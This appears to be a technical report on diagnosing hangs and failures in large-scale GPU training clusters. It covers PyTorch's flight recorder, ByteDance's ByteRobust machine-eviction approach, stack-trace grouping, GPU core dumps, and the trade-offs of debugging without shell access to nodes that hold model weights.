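The records of one job are often not enough to diagnose the 20 to 30% of timeouts that come from the network or hardware. Most of these are brief network failures, such as a connection that drops and comes back. All ranks may then have issued and started the right collective, so fr_trace finds no mismatch. More often, in an all-reduce or a broadcast, some ranks have finished and others haven't. Either way, the recorder logs the collective as a single operation, without the transfers between individual GPUs, so it cannot show which connection failed. Tracing inside NCCL is meant to provide that detail.

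A faulty GPU leaves the same pattern as a badly written GPU program that hangs. To tell them apart, PyTorch's developers recommend checking whether the same GPU has failed in unrelated jobs and whether NVIDIA's driver has logged a fault code. An operator can do both without a shell, but only with a central history of failures across the cluster. That history doesn't help when a GPU fails for the first time and the driver logs no fault code.

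Recorded data can also be incomplete when a program uses CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph is a sequence of GPU operations that the program captures once and can then relaunch with a single command, which saves CPU time. The recorder runs on the CPU and adds an entry when the program calls a collective, so it probably has no calls to record during a relaunch. Meta's engineers say they still have to test the recorder with CUDA graphs and extend its design. Yu explains in *CUDA Graph Kernel Annotations and Profiling* that performance traces ordinarily list the type, message size, group and rank of each collective, but lose these details with CUDA graphs. Programmers can add them back with annotations, but only from PyTorch 2.15 on.

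### Records that never arrived

Some users outside Meta have set up the recorder and got no records from it. In the forum thread *NCCL Flight Recorder*, a user training a weather model with eight processes on two nodes had configured PyTorch to write the records at a timeout, but the watchdogs got stuck. All eight ranks logged that they were preparing to write, then aborted ten minutes later without leaving any files. A developer replied that version 2.5 deliberately waited a long time so the system could finish writing, and that a later change had removed the wait. This explains the ten-minute delay, but it doesn't explain why the files were missing.

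A wrong setting is a more likely explanation. The user's script turned on writing but never set the buffer size, and PyTorch's documentation requires both. The default size was still zero in version 2.6, according to Debian's copy of the recorder's source code, *FlightRecorder.hpp*, and a size of zero turns the recorder off. The default is now 2,000 entries, but PyTorch's tutorial still lists writing at a timeout as off by default.

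The other user had set both options. That user's job, described in the April 2026 NVIDIA forum thread *Collective operations timeout on dual spark during distributed training*, kept failing after 36 to 72 hours on two of the company's small desktop machines. PyTorch logged that it could not find a stack trace for the failed collective, possibly because the recorder was off. Someone replied that a memory error had killed rank 1 before it could write anything, and that no setting would have changed this. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the same person also pointed out that rank 1 had received the signal to write its records, which a dead process could not have done. The user still learned from the older desync-debug tool, which was also on, that rank 1 had finished collective 1,155,873 but never joined the next one.

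Two forum threads can't show how often this happens, and Meta's rate of nearly 100% comes from far more jobs. But Meta's engineers maintain the recorder themselves, and other operators may not get the same result at their first attempt. If a record is missing on a cluster with shells, an engineer can log in and take stack traces by hand, which takes some time. Without shells, the evidence is gone when the job ends. An operator would therefore want to hang a small job on purpose, as in the two-rank tutorial, and check that every rank's file arrives before starting a long run.

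## The view that suspect machines should be replaced before the fault is explained

ByteDance's ByteRobust system often restarts a failed training job before anyone knows why it failed. It removes suspect machines, brings in spares and leaves the explanation for later. Wan and colleagues, who presented the system at the SOSP operating-systems conference in October 2025, state the rule as "Prioritize rapid isolation, not precise localization." They wanted to keep GPUs busy, but if a job can recover without an explanation, engineers also don't have to log in while it is down.

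Replacing suspect machines before the fault is explained should usually waste less GPU time than leaving the job stopped while engineers diagnose it. ByteDance's engineers once spent an hour and a half on a hang. On a job with 9,600 GPUs, a delay that long would waste 14,400 GPU-hours. Suppose software instead removes eight nodes from the job and replaces them, and seven turn out to be healthy. Those seven hold 56 GPUs, which would have to sit idle for more than ten days to waste as much. The software still has to narrow the search to a few nodes, because no operator has enough spares to replace a whole job.

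ByteRobust consists of an agent on every node and a controller outside the job. The agent takes measurements, runs tests and collects stack traces. The controller receives the results, chooses which machines to evict and restarts the job.

### Checks while the job runs

The lightest health checks run every few seconds during training. They only read status information and put no work on the GPUs. The agent checks whether network cards and switches are up and how many packets are lost. For each GPU, it reads the temperature, the bandwidth of the link to the server, and signs of failing memory. It also monitors the kernel log for events such as XID fault codes.

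Without these checks, most such faults come to light only when PyTorch's ten-minute timer runs out:

| Area | Fault | Time to detect with checks | Time to detect without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network card crash | 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Network | Connection that keeps dropping and returning | 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Network | Switch down | 60 seconds | About 10 minutes |
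| GPU | Driver hang | 10 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| GPU | GPU lost | 10 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| GPU | Overheating | 10 seconds | When measured utilisation falls |
| Host | Operating-system kernel fault | 2 seconds | About 10 minutes |

The times with checks seem to be the agent's check intervals, not averages from real incidents. The time for a switch is twice the network interval because the agent waits for two failed responses in a row.

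Checking the network card directly can be very useful when the software above it fails to report an error. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a job that should have crashed when a network card failed. Instead, it stalled until PyTorch's watchdog killed it, because a bug in the version of NCCL in use kept network-card failures from turning into errors.

ByteRobust's response to an alarm depends on how clearly the alarm points to one machine. If a GPU has disappeared or a disk has failed, the controller stops the job and evicts the node without further tests. For network problems, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because connections often recover on their own. Lablup similarly uses XID codes to decide whether to move the job to a spare node or retry on the same node.

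The agent also monitors the job itself, including its loss, gradients, logs, exit codes and network traffic. A Python error traced in the logs to a particular module triggers a return to older code. A crash or a NaN loss with no obvious source triggers tests. If the nodes exchange no data for ten minutes, or the GPUs' matrix-multiplication units are mostly idle, the controller requests stack traces.

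### Tests, retries and rollbacks after a stop

Some checks need the GPUs, so ByteRobust runs them only after the job has stopped. After an NCCL internal error, for example, the agent first runs NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), a suite of hardware tests. If the GPUs pass, the agent runs an all-to-all exchange among the GPUs within each node and compares the bandwidth with the expected value. Each node then runs a collective with its neighbours to test the connections between nodes and check that the data arrive intact. The controller evicts any machine that fails and blocks its network address so the job cannot get it back.

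If every machine passes, the controller treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again after a retry or an eviction, the controller returns to an earlier version of the training code. When that works, the developers of the new code look for the bug while training continues. As a last resort, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. About 1% of failures in 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs required this step.

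This procedure infers the cause of a failure from a successful restart instead of diagnosing it, and the inference can be wrong. If the job runs after a rollback, the new code was probably at fault, but there may instead have been an intermittent hardware fault that did not recur. The procedure would still suit a cluster without shells, because software carries out every step and, in a Weight Enclave, the older code would already be signed. A bug fix would still need a new signature.

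### How operators came to rely on health checks

Meta had made replacement routine on its research clusters before ByteDance published its design. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from two clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total. Their aim was "no second job failure from a bad node". They had seen how disruptive repeated failures could be when a job on 1,024 GPUs lost a node and then restarted 35 times, interrupting lower-priority jobs 548 times.

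Large jobs are more likely to get a bad node. If a fraction p of nodes is bad and a job receives n nodes at random, its chance of getting at least one bad node is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one bad node in a thousand, that chance is 70% for a job on 1,200 nodes and less than 1% for a job on eight. A large job restarted without removing the bad node will therefore probably get a bad node again.

Meta's scheduler could run checks before and after each job, and other checks ran every five minutes. When a check found a severe failure, such as an inaccessible GPU or an uncorrectable memory error, the scheduler removed the node immediately and restarted its jobs elsewhere. After a milder failure, the node stayed in service until its current job ended. Waiting limits the disruption from acting on weak evidence, but it works best when jobs are short, and Meta's research jobs were limited to seven days.

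The checks overlapped on purpose. On the larger cluster, 57% of faults in the link between a GPU and its server came without the expected XID code, so a monitor that only read XID codes would have missed them. Kokolis and colleagues tuned the checks until fewer than 1% of successful jobs had a failed check. That is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many faults the checks missed. Some nodes stopped responding without any check failing first. New checks also made the clusters look less reliable, because they revealed faults that had probably already been there.

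Later operators extended the idea. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a cluster scheduler that has the GPUs assigned to a job multiply two arrays before the job starts. If the multiplication fails, the scheduler sets the node aside and moves the job. Users can also set aside nodes they suspect are faulty.

Other teams focused on what happens to a node after removal. *Guard* (2026) describes a workflow in which a node with GPU or network errors goes through increasingly invasive repairs, with a health check after each, until it recovers or the operator replaces it. Reflection AI requires a node to pass 2 to 2.5 hours of stress tests on its GPUs, CPU and connections before it can return. It also counts how many times a node fails each check and allows two strikes, to catch nodes that keep failing after repair.

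Problems do seem to recur on the same few machines. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. However, operators sometimes excluded nodes as a precaution, so an exclusion does not prove that a node was defective.

### Taking a stack trace from outside the process

Health checks often find nothing when a job hangs. In those cases, ByteRobust compares what the processes are doing. Its agent uses py-spy, which engineers also run by hand, and PyTorch's flight recorder.

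According to the documentation of *py-spy 0.4.2*, the tool runs as a separate program and reads the memory of the process it inspects. On Linux it does this with the process_vm_readv system call. It finds the Python interpreter's central record, which leads to a list of threads. For each thread, it follows a chain of frames, one for every function call in progress, and the names in this chain make up the stack trace. An option adds functions written in C or C++, as much of the communication code is.

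By default, py-spy briefly pauses the process so that its memory doesn't change between reads. Users can turn off the pause, but some traces may then be incomplete. The pause should hardly matter for a process that is already stuck.

Administrator rights are often not enough to run py-spy inside a container, an isolated environment for running a program, because py-spy also needs a permission called SYS_PTRACE there. Kubernetes, which many operators use to manage containers, withholds this permission by default. *Profiling with py-spy*, a guide for the distributed Python framework Ray, notes that two of Kubernetes' standard security policies forbid adding it. CoreWeave's *Profile Python applications on SUNK* tells customers of that GPU cloud to grant the permission and relax a kernel setting on the nodes.

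Py-spy could make logins unnecessary, but it requires looser security settings on the machines that hold the weights. The operator could limit the risk by running it on the node's main operating system, from which it can inspect processes inside containers. Only this one reviewed program would then get the permission it needs, and the training containers could stay as they are.

Traces must also be collected before the job ends, because py-spy can read only a process that is still running. ByteRobust waits for ten minutes without network traffic before it collects traces, and PyTorch's default timer would kill the job at about the same time. ByteDance seems to use longer limits, since Wan and colleagues mention communication timeouts of 30 or 60 minutes. An operator who keeps the default would have to start collecting sooner.

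Training programs usually start helper processes that load data or write checkpoints, and a fault in one of these can stop the job. The trace of the main process would then show only that it is waiting. ByteRobust's agent therefore goes through the process tree on each node and picks out the launcher, data loaders and checkpoint writers as well as the training processes.

### Grouping traces, from supercomputers to pipelines

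Nobody can read thousands of stack traces one by one. Supercomputer centres had this problem long before AI companies did. *Stack Trace Analysis for Large Scale Debugging* (Arnold, Ahn and colleagues, 2007) introduced a tool called STAT, which merges the traces of all processes into one tree. Processes with the same chain of calls share a branch, and a branch splits where the calls differ. An engineer can then examine one process from each branch.

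STAT came out of work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin. At the time, one of the best parallel debuggers took more than two minutes to collect and merge traces from 4,096 processes. STAT passed traces up a tree of helper programs that merged them along the way. This took less than a second for 3,844 processes, excluding sampling time.

One of its test cases was a climate simulation with 472 processes that hung only occasionally. The engineers reproduced the hang twice in ten days of attempts. Working by hand with an ordinary debugger, they saw five large groups of processes, which was normal because the program had separate components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and a fifth to connect them. But in the atmosphere group, 335 processes were waiting while one was trying to acquire a lock it already held. When the engineers later ran STAT on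 the hung program, its tree showed the same pattern directly.

STAT left the diagnosis to a person, and Arnold and colleagues named automation as the next step. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stack Trace Analysis Tool* page, the tool has run on more than a million processes and can collect traces from NVIDIA GPUs. On the laboratory's newest machines, a script can monitor a job's output files and, if nothing new appears for 20 minutes, save the merged traces and cancel the job. A person still has to interpret the traces but doesn't have to be present when the job hangs.

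ByteRobust automates that part too. Its analysis program compares the traces as text and groups identical ones. It treats the largest groups as healthy and the rest as outliers, then looks for a parallel group that the outliers share.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with the 16-machine hang described earlier, in a job with four pipelines of four machines each. The traces fall into four groups:

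| Machines | What the stack trace shows |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Waiting to combine gradients with the other copies |
| 12 and 13 | Waiting to receive data from the next pipeline stage |
| 14 | Trying to send data |
| 15 | Stuck in an all-gather, a collective that gives every rank the data of all the others |

Machines 0 to 11 form the largest group, so the program counts them as healthy and machines 12 to 15 as outliers. The outliers make up exactly one pipeline. A data-parallel group would not explain them, because it contains one machine from each of the four copies, and three of those are waiting normally. The controller therefore evicts all four outliers and restarts the job.

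An engineer looking at the same table might infer that machines 12 to 14 are only waiting for machine 15, and remove only machine 15. ByteRobust doesn't attempt this inference. The grouped result is only four traces and a list of machine numbers, so it would fit easily within the strictest limits RAND suggests for data leaving a cluster.

### Slowdowns, and a hang that took days to explain

A single set of traces is less informative when the job is slow but still running, because even healthy ranks are at different points in the code. ByteRobust repeats the grouping every ten seconds, each time flagging the parallel group with the most outliers. After five rounds, it evicts the group with the most flags. A slow group should stand out more often than a healthy one, which may do so by chance. Arnold and colleagues had also sampled over time, because some behaviour is wrong only if it persists.

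A ByteDance training job hung while a model was being evaluated. Traces showed that the middle stages of one six-machine pipeline were stuck exchanging data, so ByteRobust replaced all six machines with spares. Engineers then ran stress tests on the removed machines in the background and found, after several days, that two had defective GPU cores. If the job had waited for this result, thousands of GPUs might have been idle for days.

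In this case, somebody still had to investigate, but on machines that were no longer part of the job. After evicting a node, an operator could erase its memory and disks, including any checkpoints, and then let an engineer log in without exposing the weights. Wan and colleagues describe no such step. Erasing would destroy the evidence of a software fault, but a permanent hardware defect should be as easy to find as before.

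### What eviction costs

The most visible drawback is that healthy machines are taken out of use. In ByteDance's 9,600-GPU jobs, a pipeline occupies eight machines, and usually only one or two of them are faulty, so evicting the pipeline removes six or seven good ones. Wan and colleagues accept this because isolating machines early helps the whole job recover faster, and the good machines can return after testing.

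Group eviction also needs more spares than single failures do. ByteRobust keeps a pool of standby machines that have already passed their checks and loaded the software. It sizes the pool from each machine's daily failure rate, assuming machines fail independently, so that there are enough spares for simultaneous failures in 99% of cases. For a test job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, that gives four spares. But one pipeline in that job uses 128 GPUs, or at least eight machines. Evicting those machines would use all four spares, and the job would have to wait while the system prepared the remaining replacements.

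Checkpoints also need care, because ByteDance keeps them on the nodes. If all copies of some part of the state were in one pipeline, evicting that pipeline would remove them all. Each rank therefore stores its backup on a machine outside all of its parallel groups.

Another drawback is that NVIDIA's diagnostics and the network tests sometimes fail healthy machines, although Wan and colleagues report only a minor effect on how much of the cluster is in use. A false alarm wastes more computing time if it stops a job that was running well. Reflection AI's 22-day training run on 6,144 GPUs went through 103 recoveries. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the job then needed 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed. The initial delay alone wastes about 1,000 GPU-hours, as much as leaving seven healthy eight-GPU nodes unused for 18 hours. Over-eviction after a hang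 avoids this waste, because the job has already stopped and must restart anyway.

The tests can also introduce faults. ByteDance once traced a drop in training speed to EUD, the diagnostic suite it runs after a stop. EUD had removed a lock on the GPUs' clock frequency, and the GPUs then ran more slowly. An operator on a cluster without shell access would need to record settings like this before and after each test, because the test results would not have shown a problem.

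Wan and colleagues expect over-eviction to become less necessary as diagnostic tools improve. They find it most useful on newly built clusters, where the hardware is ahead of the tools for testing it.

### When healthy ranks do not look alike

ByteRobust's grouping assumes that most healthy machines have identical stack traces during a single failure. This held in the 16-machine example because the three healthy pipelines had finished their work and were all waiting at the same place. The grouping would be less reliable if every pipeline stopped in the middle of a step, because some stages would be sending while others were receiving or computing, and there might be no group large enough to count as normal.

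Jobs with several kinds of process have this problem even when nothing is wrong, as the climate simulation did with its five groups. In Reflection AI's largest reinforcement learning job, about 80% of the resources went to inference nodes, which generated the model's attempts at tasks, while a smaller set of trainers updated the weights. A program that treated the largest group as healthy would mark the trainers as outliers. To avoid this, it would have to compare each process only with others of the same kind.

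Matching traces as text can also separate processes that are doing the same thing. Two ranks waiting at the same barrier may have different traces because they are at different points in the communication library's waiting loop. Arnold and colleagues saw such differences in their own trees and suggested hiding all calls below the point where the program enters the library. That makes the groups cleaner, but in some of their cases the error was visible only in the hidden calls.

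At the other extreme, all the traces may be identical, as in the failed all-reduces at Ant Group. Without outliers, ByteRobust cannot identify a parallel group to evict, so it must rely on its network checks and the tests run after training stops.

A bug in the code can make the method fail even when the groups look normal. STAT's other test case was a visualisation program that hung with 162 processes. As designed, 147 were producing data, 14 were combining it and one was also writing the result to disk. The engineers noticed that all three activities were inside one loop, attached a debugger to a process from each group, and found that a number had grown too large for its 32-bit variable, so the loop never ended. Replacing machines would not have helped, because the new ones would have run the same code. ByteRobust could recover from such a bug by returning to an earlier version of the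 code, but only if that version didn't contain the bug.

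## The view that engineers still need a live process

Some failures remain unexplained after all of the methods described so far. The records show nothing unusual, new machines fail in the same way as the old ones, and the older version of the code has the same bug. At that point, many engineers would want to examine the job while it is still running. A live process still has its whole memory, and an engineer inspecting it can use each result to decide what to check next.

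Few engineers defend this view in print, though some experts RAND interviewed came close when they objected that a cap on outgoing data would severely harm legitimate work. The view appears mostly in the advice engineers give each other. NVIDIA recommends attaching a debugger to a stuck process, and Bekman and Foreman's guide gives the commands for inspecting every node of a job by hand.

Public logbooks show how much of this work people used to do. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of an open guide to training large models, recommends logbooks as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training. It lists logbooks for two language models from 2022, Meta's OPT-175B, trained on 992 GPUs, and BLOOM, trained on 384 by the BigScience research collaboration. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), Meta's engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand 35 times in two months and cycled through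 more than 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, notes on Meta's logbook, estimates that the job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

Newer systems do much better. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes the training system ByteDance used before ByteRobust, reports that training was productive over 90% of the time on more than 10,000 GPUs. Automation probably explains much of the difference, so the old logbooks are weak evidence of what a run needs today.

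### Failures that nobody foresaw

A recorder captures only what someone thought to record. PyTorch's flight recorder logs collectives because its developers knew that jobs often hang in them, but a new kind of bug may leave evidence elsewhere.

OpenAI ran into such a bug while training GPT-4.5, and some of the people involved described it in a 2025 talk. The job crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps, a rate that one speaker called "very easy to dismiss", according to the excerpts in *GPT-4.5*. Other problems had seemingly unrelated symptoms. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the talk, the team voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. OpenAI mostly used its own GPU code and used PyTorch's standard operations only in unusual cases, which ran code that few other users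 ever reach. A single fix removed all the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug had caused silent errors and took extensive debugging to isolate.

If the team had chosen in advance what to record, it would probably not have chosen this function. But an engineer found the bug by reading the code, and the team shipped a fix to see whether the symptoms went away. Nothing in these accounts required logging in to a training node. The case is good evidence that engineers can't foresee every failure, but much weaker evidence that they need a shell.

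*MegaScale* describes when engineers had to step in during training. Each node regularly sent a central program its status, its logs and a measure of its network traffic. Training repeats the same step, so the traffic should follow a regular pattern. If the traffic stopped completely, the system started recovery automatically. If it only dropped or fluctuated, the system alerted an engineer, because it could detect a problem but not locate it. One run lasted several weeks and restarted over 100 times. Software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults, and engineers handled the rest with additional tools. Some of these were hardware faults that the automatic tests missed because they appeared only now and then.

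Even then, the engineers could often work from records. When a collective timed out, each healthy rank logged what it had been doing, but a node with a faulty GPU could hang so completely that it logged nothing. Engineers looked for the node with no log on a diagram of the job and removed it by hand. This took judgement, but they apparently didn't need a shell on the broken machine, which might not have responded to one.

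ByteDance's 16-machine hang, which took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, is a similar case. Wan and colleagues traced it to CUDA errors, and ByteRobust can now identify the faulty pipeline automatically. But engineers had to understand this type of hang before they could automate the diagnosis, and the next unfamiliar failure may need the same manual work.

### A GPU program that never finishes

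A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. The CPU launches the kernel and carries on until it needs the result. If the kernel never finishes, a Python stack trace shows where the CPU is waiting, which may be well after the line that launched the kernel. The flight recorder shows only that a collective is missing or unfinished, so engineers can't identify the stuck kernel from either one.

In *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, Kaichao You, who works on vLLM, a program for running language models, gives a small example. A GPU kernel loops forever because its exit condition never changes, and the program freezes at a later line that prints the result. Pressing Ctrl-C does nothing, because Python handles the interruption only once it is running Python code again. Engineers usually kill the process, which destroys the evidence, and then guess which code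 change caused the problem.

Cui and colleagues used NVIDIA's GPU debugger, cuda-gdb, to find broken connections. According to NVIDIA's manual, an engineer can attach it to a running process, list the active kernels, print variables from any part of the GPU's memory, and step through the code. A setting also makes a GPU stop when it hits an error and wait, with its memory intact, for someone to attach the debugger.

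The best technical argument for live access is that an engineer using a debugger doesn't have to know beforehand which variable will matter. Attaching a debugger is also a serious security problem, because the weights are in the same memory and the debugger, like py-spy, often needs extra permissions. While one node is paused, the other ranks wait for it, and PyTorch's timer may kill the job.

### Changing something and watching the result

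Observation can narrow the possible causes of a failure, but engineers often have to change something to find the right one. *MegaScale* describes a run that gradually slowed down. Timers on every rank showed that steps were getting longer while computation time stayed the same, so the delay had to be in communication. Network bandwidth was stable, and the engineers concluded that some ranks were starting the last gradient exchange late and making the others wait.

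To find out why, the engineers ran a smaller job with only two ranks in each data-parallel group. The two ranks alternated as the late one, and the gap between them grew as training went on. The engineers traced the variation to a few pieces of code, including irregular garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. After they changed or removed this code, the speed no longer declined significantly.

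The engineers used recorded timings for about half of the diagnosis and experiments for the rest. But the experiments were new jobs with new code, so an engineer without a shell could have submitted them too. The process would be slower under enclave rules because each new version would have to wait for approval.

### Saving the state of a GPU

A core dump is a file with a snapshot of a program's state. It gives engineers much of the information a debugger would, without anyone logging in. NVIDIA's driver can write one for a GPU when an error occurs or on request.

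Dumps on error help because GPU errors reach the CPU late, and the resulting error message often points to the wrong code. *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), an earlier post by You, describes a vLLM bug whose error message pointed to the code for an all-reduce. The dump showed that the fault was in a different kernel, which handled the positions of words in the text. If developers compile the program with line information, a dump can also identify the exact line.

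To allow dumps on request, the driver opens a pipe through which other programs can send data to the process. Writing to the pipe triggers a dump, even if a kernel is stuck. In You's infinite-loop example, this took less than a tenth of a second and identified the stuck kernel and the line of code. You and colleagues used the same technique, together with line information, to solve a real hang that was hard to reproduce. A monitoring program could write to the pipe on every node as soon as a job hangs, and an engineer could open the files later on a computer without a GPU. The operator has to enable dumps on request beforehand, since NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* lists them as off by default.

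A full dump includes the GPU's memory, and therefore the weights, and can run to hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. You recommends settings that leave the memory out, which makes the file small and removes almost everything secret, although a few values may remain in the GPU's registers. But if a kernel loops forever because of a bad value in memory, the smaller dump shows the loop but not the value.

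GPU dumps have other limits:

- You advises against turning on dumps for errors in production, because the extra checks slow the GPU down.
- Hardware faults, such as a failed connection to another GPU, don't trigger a dump, because no single thread on the GPU caused them.
- A GPU dump doesn't show which CPU code launched the kernel. umiswing, in *Can cuda-gdb backtrace to a function in \*.cpp when debugging core file?*, asked NVIDIA's forum how to find this, and the answer was that the debugger doesn't support it, because the CPU has moved on by then.
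- NVIDIA's Confidential Compute mode shields GPU memory from the rest of the server, and dumps work in that mode only if the operator also turns on a special mode for developer tools. An operator of a Weight Enclave might have to choose between the dumps and the full protection.

The best evidence for stored dumps comes from CPUs. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes rare crashes in Rockset, a data service that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Engineers spent days studying individual dumps and made no progress because they assumed that all the crashes had one cause. They then had ChatGPT write a script to classify every production dump from the past year, and the crashes fell into two groups. Those in one group all came from a single region and had a clear start date. The engineers traced them to one physical machine whose processor made arithmetic mistakes.

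The other group came from a bug that had been in a widely used library for more than 18 years. The program crashed if an operating system signal arrived between two particular instructions while it was handling an error. The gap between those instructions lasted about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds and signals came every 10⁻² seconds, so each error had about a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a crash. An overloaded machine could handle 10⁴ errors per second, so it would crash about once every 10⁴ seconds, or roughly three hours.

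Nobody had foreseen either problem, and the engineers explained both without attaching a debugger to a crashing process. They did inspect running programs to see which of two libraries was in use, but any copy of the program would presumably have shown that. These cases are a strong reply to the argument from unforeseen failures, because a full dump preserves even what nobody thought to record. On a training node, however, a full dump includes the weights, so the dumps and the analysis would have to stay inside the enclave. A job that slows down without crashing also produces no dump unless something requests one.

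### Fixed commands run by a service

An engineer could ask a service to run one of a fixed set of diagnostic commands instead of opening a shell. ByteRobust's controller already requests stack traces this way, and an operator could add GPU dumps and other routine checks to the set.

Many debugging sessions need only a stack trace. NVIDIA's page on stuck processes describes a job that hangs during shutdown because NCCL is waiting for the program to delete a CUDA graph. An engineer could find this by attaching a debugger and reading the stack, but an automatic trace that includes C++ functions should show the same thing.

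The service could also restart a job with different settings. For a stuck server, vLLM's troubleshooting guide suggests more detailed logging and a setting that makes the CPU wait for each kernel to finish. Neither requires new code. However, Kaichao You found that making the CPU wait couldn't identify a faulty kernel inside a CUDA graph. It also changes the program's timing, so a bug that depends on timing may disappear.

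A fixed list of commands won't cover questions that nobody expected, and in an enclave a new command would have to wait for approval like any other new code. The operator could avoid this delay by making the commands more flexible, for example by letting engineers choose which variable to read. But with enough flexibility, the commands would amount to shell access.

### Reproducing the failure elsewhere

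Engineers could also run the same code on a separate cluster, using random weights or a public model's weights. They could then log in, attach debuggers and change whatever they liked without exposing anything valuable. This should work well for bugs that occur on every run, whatever the weights.

A fault in one GPU won't appear on other hardware, so a test for it has to run on the suspect machine. ByteDance's ByteRobust has a test that doesn't need the real weights. After a NaN loss, every machine loads a small model with fixed weights and the same type of structure as the real one, then runs one training step on the same input. The results should match bit for bit, and ByteRobust removes any machine whose result differs.

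If that fails, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the job. It keeps the sizes of the tensor and pipeline groups, because general stress tests change the communication pattern and may not trigger the fault. It divides the machines into groups twice. In Wan and colleagues' example with 24 machines, the first division groups consecutive machines in fours, and the second groups every sixth machine. If the replay fails in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15, and then in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, machine 13 is at fault. The method assumes that only one machine is bad and that the fault shows up in both replays.

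Some faults don't reappear in tests. OpenAI's engineers stress-tested the bad Rockset machine for several weeks and never reproduced the error, although the crashes stopped once they took the machine out of service. Wan and colleagues list temperature, timing and the particular input among the causes of silent data corruption, so a test with different weights may miss a fault that the real job triggers.

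Other problems appear only at full scale. *MegaScale* reports that identical jobs ran at different speeds on tens of thousands of GPUs, which had not happened in smaller experiments. About 0.5% of the machines were slowing the job down, but tests on single GPUs had found no clear differences between them. Wan and colleagues also mention bugs in new code that small tests fail to catch. OpenAI did several very large test runs before GPT-4.5 and still had to track down the summation bug during the real training run.

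Rare bugs take especially long to reproduce on a small test cluster. If a job crashes on average once in 1,000 steps, engineers need to run about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. If each GPU is equally likely to trigger the bug, they would need about 30,000 steps on a cluster a tenth of the size.

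## Whether hangs come from machines or from code, and whether tracing can tell

Operators that publish the causes of their hangs disagree about whether machines or code cause most of them. In each of Meta's four training systems, more than 60% of timeouts began on the CPU, and at most 30% came from the network or hardware. By contrast, Wan and colleagues examined a month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and attributed 21 of 26 hangs (81%) to infrastructure and five to user code.

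Engineers need to know the cause of a hang to choose a fix, such as replacing a node with a broken GPU or returning to an older version of the code to remove a bug. The cause also determines whether they can work from saved records or have to test the machine itself.

A third set of figures, from Ant Group, is closer to Meta's. Gu and colleagues sorted a year of hangs by what the ranks were doing. In 58.9%, GPUs in the same group were running inconsistent operations, and in another 11.8%, some ranks never entered the collective. Hardware and driver faults caused the remaining 29.3%.

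### Why the counts differ

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With only 26 hangs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of infrastructure faults at ByteDance runs from 62% to 91%, but even 62% is about twice Meta's figure. That interval is valid only if the hangs were independent, though, and one bad switch could have caused several.

Definitions probably explain some of the difference. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance count any fault in the underlying hardware or software as infrastructure, including faults in remote storage and in the program that manages the network switches. Meta's engineers sort timeouts by where they begin. If a storage service stops responding while a rank is saving a checkpoint, Meta would probably call this a CPU-side problem, because the rank's CPU is stuck, while ByteDance would call it infrastructure. Replacing the node or changing the training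 code wouldn't help, so it would be wrong to read every CPU-side problem as a bug or every infrastructure fault as a bad machine.

The share of machine faults also depends on job size, because they become more frequent as a job uses more nodes, while a bug that affects every run usually shows up in a small test first. Wan and colleagues looked only at jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, which probably raised their share of machine faults. Meta's engineers don't give the size of their jobs, and most of their systems train recommendation models, whose code can take different paths depending on the data.

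ByteDance's health checks remove a node with a lost GPU or a dead network card within seconds, often before the job counts as hung. Without these checks, infrastructure would probably account for even more of ByteDance's hangs, and the gap would be wider.

ByteDance's large jobs also have bugs. In the same month, user code caused 41 of 62 illegal-memory-access errors. Wan and colleagues also report that, in two training runs on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns by evicting machines and 25 by returning to older code. These counts include slowdowns, and a successful restart doesn't prove the cause, but the share resolved by evicting machines is far below 81%. An operator can't safely choose a remedy based on an average and has to find the cause of each hang.

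### What happens inside a collective

PyTorch's flight recorder often can't help diagnose a hang once every rank has started the same collective, because it logs the collective as a single operation. *Mycroft*, a paper on ByteDance's tracing system, describes a job in which a GPU became defective during training. All the ranks got stuck in network communication at almost the same time, and no machine produced an error message. PyTorch's timer ended the job ten minutes later. Engineers had no evidence that pointed to a particular machine, so they ran a series of benchmarks, and the fault reappeared only after they had trained a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

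A collective between nodes involves many smaller steps, and any of them can stall while the flight recorder shows only that the collective has started. NCCL opens several channels between each pair of ranks and splits the data into chunks, typically of a few megabytes. For each chunk, a program on the GPU copies the data into a buffer. A CPU thread called the proxy then has the network card send the chunk and waits for confirmation that it arrived.

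Mycroft's developers added fewer than ten measuring points to NCCL, which count the chunks that have completed each step. While a collective is in progress, Mycroft saves the counts at short intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. A stuck collective therefore leaves a record of how far it got. The pattern of the counts suggests which part failed:

| Chunk counts on a rank | Possible cause on this rank | Possible cause elsewhere |
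|---|---|---|
| All zero | Communication not set up | Another rank is blocking this one |
| More prepared than sent | Network fault | Receiver not ready |
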